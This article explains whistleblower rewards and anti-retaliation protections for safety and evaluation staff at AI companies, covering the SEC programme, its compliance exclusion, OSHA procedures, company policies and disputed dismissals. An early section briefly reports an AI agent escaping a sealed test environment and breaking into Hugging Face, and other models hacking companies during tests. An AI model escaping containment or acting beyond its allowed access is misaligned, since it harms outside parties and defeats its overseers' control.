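# Whistleblower rewards and protections for AI safety and evaluation staff

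## Safety staff, whistleblower rewards and whistleblower protection

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, usually their own employer, to someone who can act on it. Governments encourage such reports in two ways. A *whistleblower reward* is a government payment, usually a share of a penalty, to someone whose information led to that penalty. *Whistleblower protection* is a legal ban on retaliation against people who report, with remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. Legislatures wrote most of these laws to address fraud, unsafe workplaces and other illegal conduct, so they fit artificial intelligence (AI) awkwardly, especially for people inside AI companies whose job is to look for danger.

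*Safety staff* are employees of an AI company who evaluate, red-team, monitor or audit its models, or manage their risks. Evaluators measure what a model can do, for example whether it would really help someone make a pathogen. Red-teamers attack a model to get it to misbehave. Monitoring staff watch what it does in use, internal auditors check whether teams followed the company's own procedures, and risk managers work out how a bad result should affect a release. Companies also rely on *outside evaluators*, people or organisations that test or audit a model without being employees. Outsiders do a large proportion of the serious testing, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

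### What safety staff see

Much of what these staff know comes from tests before a model's release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes such tests as early indicators of how a model may affect society and warns that the public may take them as assurances of safety. Outsiders could see little of the work behind the tests. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score was 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about the measures against those risks.

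Staff may also learn of incidents before anyone else can explain them. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. The people who could connect the break-in with the test worked at OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

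Evaluators can also compare a model's test results with what the company publishes about them, whereas outsiders see only what is published. Many developers have a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities they regard as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowing is probably the only way for regulators and the public to find out whether companies apply their voluntary standards. This is slightly overstated, since outside evaluators and some legal reporting duties now offer other routes, but both depend heavily on what the company hands over.

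### From a tip to a payment

The best-known reward programme belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) give the route:

1. The whistleblower sends the SEC written information about a possible violation of the securities laws, on a set form and under penalty of perjury. Someone who wants to stay anonymous must act through a lawyer.
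2. SEC staff sort the tips and pass the promising ones to investigators.
3. The SEC brings an enforcement action. Only an action that ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million can lead to an award.
4. The SEC posts a notice of the case, and the whistleblower has 90 days to file a claim.
5. Staff issue a preliminary decision, which the claimant has 60 days to contest, and the Commission then decides. A claimant who gets nothing can go to a federal appeals court.
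6. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it has collected.

The SEC bases a whistleblower's award on the money it collects. If it wins an order for $20 million and collects $8 million, the award is 10 to 30 percent of the $8 million, or between $0.8 million and $2.4 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and saved investigators a great deal of time. The SEC granted the award but made no payment, because it had not yet collected anything. It pays awards from a fund financed by the sanctions.

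The whistleblower must act voluntarily, before an authority asks for the information, and the tip must contain *original information*, meaning information from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis that the authority does not already have. Pointing the SEC to a public document does not qualify, but an analysis of public documents can qualify if it reveals something they do not show on their face. Only individuals can be whistleblowers under the programme, so a testing firm cannot claim an award, though someone who works for one can try.

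Whistleblowers who report to the SEC are unlikely to receive an award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips (some 12,000 of them from two people), awarded a little over $60 million to 48 individuals and turned down 275. In fiscal 2026 it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). These figures don't give a success rate, because the tips and awards in a given year mostly belong to different cases.

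### From retaliation to a remedy

Whistleblower protection covers how an employer treats a person who reported, whether or not the company is penalized. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by LawAI, a legal research group that works on AI, argues that the public's interest in seeing laws enforced justifies some interference with an employer's freedom to fire. No general federal statute in the United States protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate laws for railways, food, aviation, securities and other fields, and state laws fill some of the gaps.

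A whistleblower can report to the employer, a government body or the public, and each statute specifies which of these reports it covers. California's main whistleblower law, for instance, covers reports to a government agency and within the company. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, counts dismissal, demotion, cuts in pay or hours, blacklisting, intimidation and threats as retaliation.

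An employee who suffers any of these can, under most of the federal statutes, complain to OSHA or sue. Unlike a tip to the SEC, a complaint to OSHA cannot be anonymous, according to the agency's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint*. OSHA gathers evidence from both sides. If the case goes ahead, it then sends them a letter with its findings and any remedies, and either side can usually object and have an administrative law judge hear the case, according to OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation*. For complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law of 2002, OSHA (2015) set the later steps. The judge hears the case afresh, a review board in the Labor Department can review the judge's decision, and after that the courts can. An employee who wins may get back the job, lost earnings and benefits.

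A whistleblower case can take years. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, cite the case of the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, in which the OSHA investigation alone lasted nearly four years.

To win, the employee must show that the report was a protected act. OSHA generally accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a violation occurred or could occur, even if that belief was mistaken. The employee must also connect the report to the punishment. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends a two-step test for this. The employee shows that the report was a contributing factor, and the employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

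### Two ways to fall outside the law

Safety staff can lose the reward, the protection or both, and for different reasons.

Some reward programmes, including the SEC's, have an *exclusion rule* that makes compliance and audit staff (employees whose main job is to check that an organisation follows the law and its own rules) ineligible for a reward, wholly or with exceptions. It is unclear whether someone who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities counts as compliance or audit staff, and the answer may depend on where the company places them in its organisation chart.

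State whistleblower laws do not consistently protect *duty speech*, a report or warning that an employee makes as part of the normal job. Safety researchers, red-teamers and evaluators routinely make such reports. Ganz and Koch expect employers to exploit this by arguing that a dismissed evaluator was "merely doing their job" when she gave the warning. If a court accepts the argument, her claim fails before the court considers why the company dismissed her. An engineer from another team who came across the same test result and reported it would not face this objection.

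Being ineligible for a whistleblower award does not make someone ineligible for protection against retaliation, or vice versa. An internal auditor who cannot receive an award may still have a good retaliation claim if the company fires him for going to the SEC. A red-teamer may be free to seek an award, but a memo she sent to her manager may not support a retaliation claim.

### Dangers that break no law

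Employees in any role at an AI company may also lack protection when they report a dangerous model, because ordinary whistleblower statutes protect reports of lawbreaking and the model may not break any law.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is the most important statute because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in the state. It protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. LawAI gives the example of a company whose internal tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester wants to tell the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect her unless the release violated a law or regulation. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about a company that releases a model without following its own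 safety policy, which may clearly pose a risk and still be legal.

Other American law offers only limited help. Forty-four states recognise a "public policy exception", under which an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates established public policy. Wilson and colleagues report that even under this exception, courts have asked whistleblowers to identify a specific statutory violation. LawAI takes a more generous view, holding that whistleblowing often qualifies when it improves public safety. But it concedes that even a lawyer will struggle to predict what a given court will do, and this uncertainty is most of the problem for someone deciding whether to speak.

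Employees have tried to frame safety concerns as violations of existing law. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC. According to Wilson and colleagues, they argued partly that the company had failed to meet its public safety commitments and had thereby misled investors, which would be securities fraud. A weakness of this argument is that it gives employees nothing to report if their company has made no safety commitments.

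Legislators have reasons to protect only reports of lawbreaking. A court can check such a report against a statute, whereas a warning about a model's dangers is partly a forecast. Companies also fear that broader protection would expose their secrets. LawAI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a firm could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone who had access to them. The law could still protect warnings about dangers that aren't illegal, and LawAI proposes limiting that protection, if necessary, to reports made to a designated government office.

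The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, goes beyond reports of violations and protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". According to Sayidali and colleagues, states other than New York protect only reports of violations; LawAI adds Illinois as an exception, with a law worded almost identically to the federal one. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply the federal standard to AI companies. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

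The gap has also narrowed since June 2025, when Wilson and colleagues wrote that nothing about developing dangerous AI was illegal. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists duties under California and EU law on incident reporting, model evaluation and risk management. Breaching a California duty violates state law, so section 1102.5 should now cover some reports that it would not have covered before. The California duties come from SB 53, which also has its own whistleblower provisions. Section 1102.5 still does not cover dangers that no rule has anticipated, and there will be many of them with a technology this new.

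The difficulty is greater for rewards than for protection. A reasonable belief can be enough for protection even if it is mistaken, but a reward is a share of a penalty, and there is no penalty where no rule forbids the conduct.

### The evaluator's case

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company in California is responsible for testing new models before release and reporting the results to her manager. She finds that a new model crosses a danger threshold in the company's published safety framework, but the company states in its draft public report that the model does not. Ten days before the planned release, she points out the error to her manager, who declines to correct it.

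## How safety staff raise concerns now, and what it can cost them

The evaluator can now take the error to a safety lead, the company's compliance team or an anonymous reporting line. Some of these routes lead to the board. She can also go to a regulator at any stage. In 75% of successful SEC cases, the whistleblower had reported internally first, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that supports people who report dangers at AI companies.

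AIWI adds that in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented, the person had reported internally first. The two percentages describe different groups, so the evaluator can't use them to work out how much risk an internal report would add. Part of the gap is probably because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about. If she reports only internally, the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation rules also won't protect her, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that they cover only people who have reported to the SEC. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious.

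### What the companies have published

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It told staff to report other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not made public.

As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing comparable, according to AIWI. xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025) that it had a non-public policy that applied only to its own employees, which would leave out outside evaluators. Meta and Alphabet did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. One AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get such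 policies published.

The table sets the policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January beside the reporting commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives a safety report | The Compliance team, directly or through an anonymous line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or at least one executive who does not report to that officer |
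| What happens next | Compliance reviews it with subject-matter experts | The company investigates promptly and documents its findings |
| When the board hears of it | If Compliance escalates it to the board's safety committee | Every quarter for all reports; promptly for a substantiated report of a material safety risk |
| Route around management | No separate internal route | A board member is one of the recipients if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer |
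| Retaliation | Forbidden, with discipline up to dismissal for those who retaliate | The company promises to protect reporters |

OpenAI's policy covers far more subjects, but Anthropic commits to doing more with the reports it accepts. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists other channels for staff to raise other safety concerns, including an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a forum for suggesting improvements. Since a March update (Anthropic, 2026), staff can also ask informally whether something might be a breach before reporting it.

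### A review or an investigation

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. When someone reports misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, check for conflicts of interest, interview the people involved and give an update within 30 days. When someone reports a safety concern, Compliance asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance can close the matter after concluding that the appropriate people were involved in the decision, without finding that the decision was right.

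So OpenAI's classification of the evaluator's complaint matters a great deal. The company lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If her manager knew that the draft report was wrong and left it that way, she has a case for an investigation. If he honestly read the test result another way, she would probably get a review of whether he was the right person to decide. She can't easily know which is true, so her best course may be to report the matter as both a safety concern and misconduct.

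AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier policy. It judged that the new policy met eight of them at least in part, and it praised the new deadlines. But those deadlines apply only to misconduct reports. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised them when the review is over. Even the 30-day update would be too slow for an evaluator with ten days left before release.

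One reasonable argument for the lighter procedure is that specialists often disagree in good faith about what a test shows, and a company that formally investigated every such disagreement would make its staff afraid to argue. OpenAI says that judging these concerns takes a lot of context, so it wants people to raise them in research and launch discussions first. But the procedure offers little to someone whose concern has already been rejected in those discussions.

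An evaluator at Anthropic would have to show that the company had broken its own policy, and this has probably become harder. Older versions of the policy contained more fixed requirements. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, a breach that staff could have shown from the dates alone. Anthropic has since concluded that specific lists of required controls are too rigid for future models, and it prefers to describe what sort of argument a developer should make about risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. A misstated test result in a public report might well still count as a breach, but an evaluator who thinks the company's overall risk argument is weak would have less evidence that the policy had been broken.

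### When the recipient made the decision

Safety staff often can't report a concern to someone independent, because their reports feed directly into a release decision and the senior people who understand the evidence are the ones who made that decision. By contrast, an engineer who finds accounting fraud can usually report it to someone who had no part in it.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions and also receives reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. The same officer and the chief executive have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An evaluator who objects to an assessment may therefore be complaining to one of the people who approved it.

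Anthropic partly addresses this problem in two ways. First, staff can report to another executive instead, and a report about the officer's own conduct must include a board member among its recipients. Anthropic does not say that this board member must come from outside management, so an executive with a board seat would qualify. Under the December 2025 policy, reports about the officer's conduct went to the company's president. Second, Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so many people besides the evaluator could notice and report a discrepancy with the public version.

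OpenAI's Compliance team does not approve releases, so it has more distance from those decisions. This improves on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which let staff go to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the anonymous line. Transformer criticised the legal team's central role because the same lawyers would defend the company if the whistleblower sued. AIWI still finds it unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal and from executives. It also found no way to appeal an outcome and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, although California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel with safeguards of this kind. OpenAI may do some of this in practice without having written it down.

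Anonymity helps safety staff less than it helps most employees. OpenAI says it cannot identify a person from the technical traces of an anonymous report. But if three people ran a test and one of them has already argued with the manager about it, the manager can guess who reported it without those traces. That employee could lower the risk by getting colleagues to join the report, but this would expose them too.

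### How much a promise is worth

OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention. The ban covers demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation as well as dismissal. It is broader than the California statute discussed earlier because it doesn't require anyone to identify a broken law.

An employee may not be able to enforce the policy in court. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", meaning that either side can end the job at any time for any lawful reason. AIWI warns that an internal policy is enforceable only if the company explicitly says it is and does not disclaim it in the employment contract. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Without some exclusion of this kind, an employee who performs poorly could prevent managers from dealing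 with it by filing a complaint. But the exclusion also means that a dispute over retaliation easily becomes a dispute over the quality of the employee's work, and the employer holds most of the records about that.

The ban also covers reports to outside authorities, which staff may make without telling the company first. OpenAI lists regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the California Attorney General as examples, but not newspapers or research nonprofits. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Its terms for EU staff are slightly broader because EU law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger or a failure to act on an earlier report.

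### Agreements that outlast the job

OpenAI's policies followed a dispute about what its former employees were allowed to say. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, left in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He expected to lose his vested equity, which he said made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity and said that the company had never used it. OpenAI then released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, and Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares. But the provision could still pressure employees to sign, because they had to decide before they knew whether OpenAI would use it.

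In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter called "Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous process through which staff could reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic both take anonymous reports, but company staff normally receive them first, which falls short of what the letter asked for.

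Whistleblowers took the agreements to the SEC the next month. Their letter is described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a Washington Post report. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and that the agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower compensation. If the allegations are accurate, the agreements would have interfered with both rewards and protection. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators.

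Anthropic now commits not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause may still raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. This goes further than a right to contact regulators, but the duty to protect confidential information still applies.

Contract terms can also restrict what someone says long after publication. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, its owner Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it. Transformer describes her on stage in London, gesturing to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

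### Dismissals in dispute

Since late 2025, several people have said that an AI or robotics company fired them for raising safety concerns. The employers that have responded have given other reasons.

The former head of product safety at Figure AI sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a colleague, which she denies. It denies that the dismissal was related to her objections.

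In June 2026 a former xAI engineer filed a lawsuit in California state court. He alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The case matters here partly because he was an engineer, so xAI may find it harder to dismiss his warnings as duty speech, meaning speech that was part of his job.

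OpenAI's dismissal of three employees around the start of October 2026 is the case most relevant to evaluators. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions, and two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any of its intellectual property.

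OpenAI says it fired the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information. It denies retreating from its safety commitments and said it agreed with the recommendations they made in an open letter, including continued work with outside researchers.

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired them, and that their contact with outsiders or their handling of information was a factor. The public evidence does not establish whether they broke a rule or whether OpenAI would have fired anyone else for the same conduct. Under the two-step test that Ganz and Koch recommend, the employees would first need to have made a protected report, and conversations with a research organisation might not qualify. If they did qualify, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired anyone else for the same conduct.

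Restrictions on disclosure are a particular hazard for safety staff, whose work can require them to discuss sensitive matters with outsiders. OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, a project that required such discussions. Yet its whistleblowing policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and a nonprofit is not one of the authorities to which staff may always report. The company decides what it has authorised, so an employee who is allowed to talk to an outside evaluator can still break the policy by sharing too much. The company has reason to restrict disclosure, since an employee with access to a frontier model's details could do great damage by passing them on. Written rules on what staff may share with each outside evaluator would protect both the staff and the company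 better than judging disclosures afterwards.

The three former employees say the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak. The claim is plausible, but they are in conflict with the company, and it would be hard for outsiders to check.

Other employees leave before any such conflict. A researcher at Anthropic resigned in September 2026 with dire warnings about AI. KJZZ says the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity had vested.

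### What safety staff stand to lose

Lost pay is the largest cost anyone has quantified. Ganz and Koch put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. That makes the equity worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. The data are self-reported, and safety staff may earn more or less than the typical engineer, so these figures indicate only the rough scale.

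Equity usually vests over several years, and an employee who leaves or loses the job forfeits the part that has not vested. In a fast-growing company, that part may be worth far more than when it was granted. Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell without the company's cooperation. Ganz and Koch note that existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly cover equity. They think a court would probably let a successful whistleblower recover lost equity, but they want legislators to make this explicit, because employees need to know this before deciding whether to report.

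The longer an investigation takes, the more pay a whistleblower can lose. The investigation in the Boeing case took nearly four years, and pay at the Anthropic median over that time would come to about $2.2 million. An evaluator's skills are in such demand that she would probably find other work long before then and lose less, though a new employer may not match the equity.

For employees without US citizenship or permanent residence, dismissal can also mean having to leave the country. Workers on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or depart, so Ganz and Koch slightly overstate the risk when they write that a dismissed worker's visa will be revoked. A retaliation case takes far longer than 60 days, however, and a worker who had to leave would have to pursue it from abroad. Ganz and Koch propose temporary permission to stay for whistleblowers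 who can show reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported took place.

A safety specialist who raises concerns may also struggle to find her next job. Only a few companies build frontier models, and their researchers know one another. If she wants to work on the most capable systems, she has no other employers to choose from. The alternatives are mostly research groups, nonprofits and government. The former xAI engineer now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Such a job can suit someone very well but pay a fraction of the former salary.

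Legal fees depend on how long the case runs. In California, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover her legal fees from the employer, and she doesn't have to pay the employer's fees if she loses. Ganz and Koch recommend the same rule elsewhere. Until she wins, she needs free help or a lawyer willing to wait for payment. AIWI offers defence grants and keeps a list of lawyers who take such cases for free.

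### Retaliation in thirty famous cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) estimated how often whistleblowers suffer for blowing the whistle. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, from intelligence to energy, but not frontier AI. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work.

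Between 17 and 20 of the whistleblowers (57% to 67%) suffered retaliation. The upper figure includes three people whose cases had too little information to decide.

| Outcome | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
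| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Harassment was somewhat more common than dismissal. This matters for safety staff because a company can push an evaluator out of important projects without firing her, which would be harder for her to prove than a dismissal.

These rates are a poor guide to the risk an evaluator takes by writing to Compliance. Beri and Baker caution that their sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower exposed the wrongdoing. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so the true rate among all people who report is probably lower, perhaps much lower. The sample also leaves out people whose reports failed and who may have suffered unnoticed, which biases the rates somewhat downward. The sample is so small that, even for the lists Beri and Baker drew it from, 17 cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

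AI companies could produce better figures for their own staff. They know how many people use their internal channels, and they could track those people's pay, promotions and employment over the following few years. AIWI has asked them to publish such data. Anthropic has committed to monitoring how its reporting policy works and has informally shared some information on its use, but as of January 2026 no frontier company regularly published data on what happened to its whistleblowers.

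## How the SEC's reward rule excludes compliance and audit staff

A whistleblower reward could make up for some of the pay that safety staff risk losing by reporting. The SEC's programme is the obvious one to try, but its exclusion rule may make AI evaluators ineligible.

The exclusion is in Rule 21F-4(b)(4). eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, from the federal government's online code of regulations, gives the text as of June 2026. The rule does not stop anyone from reporting. It works through a chain of definitions:

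1. The SEC pays only for original information.
2. Information is original only if it comes from the whistleblower's "independent knowledge" or "independent analysis".
3. If the whistleblower obtained the information because she held one of certain roles, the SEC treats it as neither.
4. Her information is therefore not original, and she gets nothing for it.

The exclusion applies however useful the information is. One claimant complained that staff had not acknowledged how useful the information was. The SEC replied in its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* of 4 November 2022 that the exclusion made this argument irrelevant.

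The exclusion affects only the reward and not protection against retaliation, as the SEC (2010) made clear when it proposed the programme's rules.

### The excluded roles

The rule covers four groups:

- Officers, directors, trustees and partners, if someone told them of alleged misconduct or they learned of it through the organisation's processes for dealing with possible violations of law.
- Employees whose "principal duties involve compliance or internal audit responsibilities", and people who work for or with an outside firm hired to do such work.
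- People who work for or with a firm hired to investigate possible violations of law.
- People at public accounting firms, if they learned of a client's violation during work that the securities laws require.

Officers can qualify for awards in more situations than compliance staff can. In its release explaining the final rules, the SEC (2011) wrote that an officer who discovers other senior managers breaking the securities laws can still seek an award. In a 2026 order, the SEC found an officer eligible partly because the information came from ordinary work, not from a colleague's report or the compliance process. Compliance staff, by contrast, are ineligible whether they find the violation in a review or hear about it from someone else.

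The SEC's definition of an officer includes vice presidents, so a vice president who heads a safety team could be ineligible for an award based on misconduct that her staff reported to her, but eligible for one based on what she saw herself. If the SEC also regarded her as compliance staff, she would be ineligible for either award.

For lawyers, separate exclusions cover privileged communications and information obtained by representing a client. Another exclusion applies if an American court finds that the whistleblower obtained the information by committing a crime. The SEC decided not to extend this exclusion to violations of civil law, so breaking a confidentiality agreement should not by itself disqualify someone from an award.

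### Information from an excluded colleague

The rule also excludes information that a whistleblower obtained from an excluded person. This is meant to stop an excluded auditor from passing information to a friend who then claims the award. The SEC gave the example of a senior officer who receives a report of possible violations and hands it to an assistant. The assistant can't seek an award as long as the officer can't.

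The clause does not apply if the whistleblower reports a violation involving the excluded person. The SEC added this limit after a commenter gave the hypothetical example of an employee who overhears a compliance officer admit to taking part in a Ponzi scheme. Under the proposed wording, that employee would have received no reward.

At an AI company, the clause could affect people who don't work in compliance. If the SEC counted evaluators as compliance staff, an engineer who learned from an evaluator that the company had misreported a test result would be ineligible for an award for as long as the evaluator was. The engineer would have a better claim if he had come across the result in his own work.

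### Preventing financial injury

An excluded person can still receive an award if one of three exceptions applies. Under the injury exception, the person must reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to stop the company from doing something likely to cause serious harm to the finances or property of the company or its investors.

An evaluator who believed that a model would help someone make a pathogen could not rely on the danger to life alone. She would have to argue that releasing the model would also cause serious financial damage, perhaps because victims would sue the company. She would need to be specific about the damage. In the November 2022 order, the SEC turned down a claimant who alleged substantial harm to investors without identifying a particular injury that was likely to follow. The SEC also expects most people who rely on this exception to show that responsible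 managers knew of the imminent violation and weren't taking steps to prevent it.

Lawyers have a broader exception because their exclusions do not apply where the ethics rules for lawyers permit disclosure. Nearly every state has adopted some form of the model ethics rules, which let a lawyer reveal client information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. An AI company's lawyer might therefore be eligible in a life-threatening case where its internal auditor was not, if the case also involved a securities violation. This difference may be an accident of drafting. The injury exception for compliance and audit staff resembles the SEC's own conduct rule for lawyers, which also mentions only financial injury, but lawyers can rely on the state rules as well.

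### Impeding an investigation

Another exception applies if the whistleblower reasonably believes the company is doing something that will impede an investigation of the misconduct. The SEC's examples were destroying documents and improperly influencing witnesses.

A company's reluctance to investigate does not qualify for this exception. The claimant in the November 2022 order feared that companies were delaying their inquiries, did not want to self-report, and were trying to avoid a written record of when they had discovered problems. The SEC found none of this comparable to destroying documents or influencing witnesses. An evaluator would therefore have a weak case under this exception if her manager ignored a test result, but a strong one if the manager told her to delete it.

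### Waiting 120 days

The remaining exception lets excluded staff qualify after 120 days. The period starts on the day the whistleblower gives the information to the company's audit committee, its chief legal officer, its chief compliance officer, someone in an equivalent post, or her own supervisor. If the circumstances showed that one of these people already knew when she received the information, the period starts on the day she received it. Otherwise, she can't qualify by keeping quiet for 120 days.

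Someone who reports through an internal channel should check that doing so starts the waiting period. The rule's list of recipients doesn't include an anonymous reporting line or a safety lead who isn't her supervisor. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might count as the equivalent of a chief compliance officer, but it would be safer to tell her supervisor too and keep a record. The claimant in the November 2022 order said that the companies had known of the misconduct for months or years, but lost on this point for lack of evidence.

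The SEC said it had set a fixed period so that whistleblowers would know when they became eligible. It denied that the 120 days were a "grace period" for companies. A company that reports its own misconduct promptly can expect more leniency than one that waits.

The SEC also uses 120 days as a deadline. If an ordinary employee reports internally and then sends the SEC the same information within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported on the date of her internal report, ahead of anyone who reported in between. She must meet the same deadline to get credit for what the company tells the SEC as a result of her internal report, a requirement that a federal appeals court restated in 2026 in *Jane Doe v. SEC*.

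Compliance staff who rely on the 120-day exception can hardly use either benefit. They must wait at least 120 days before reporting to the SEC, but both benefits require a report within 120 days, so they can meet both requirements only on the last day, if at all. If a colleague goes to the SEC while they wait, the SEC may already have most of their information by the time they report, though they can still get credit for any material information they add.

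The wait also delays Dodd-Frank protection, which starts only when an employee reports to the SEC. A compliance officer who delays her report to qualify for an award therefore spends four months without that protection, just after telling her employer what she has found.

### Why the SEC excluded these staff

The SEC (2010) mainly feared that rewards would tempt people to bypass their company's own procedures. Someone who found a violation in an audit could report it to the SEC before the company could investigate, fix and report it. The SEC called this "front running", a term usually used for brokers who trade ahead of their clients.

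The SEC's argument for excluding compliance staff concerned internal procedures, which helps to explain why the exclusion can end after 120 days. One could also object that a reward would pay these staff twice, since they already receive a salary for finding violations, but waiting would not solve that problem. The SEC made a similar argument only about outside accountants, who it said should not get "a windfall from performing their duties".

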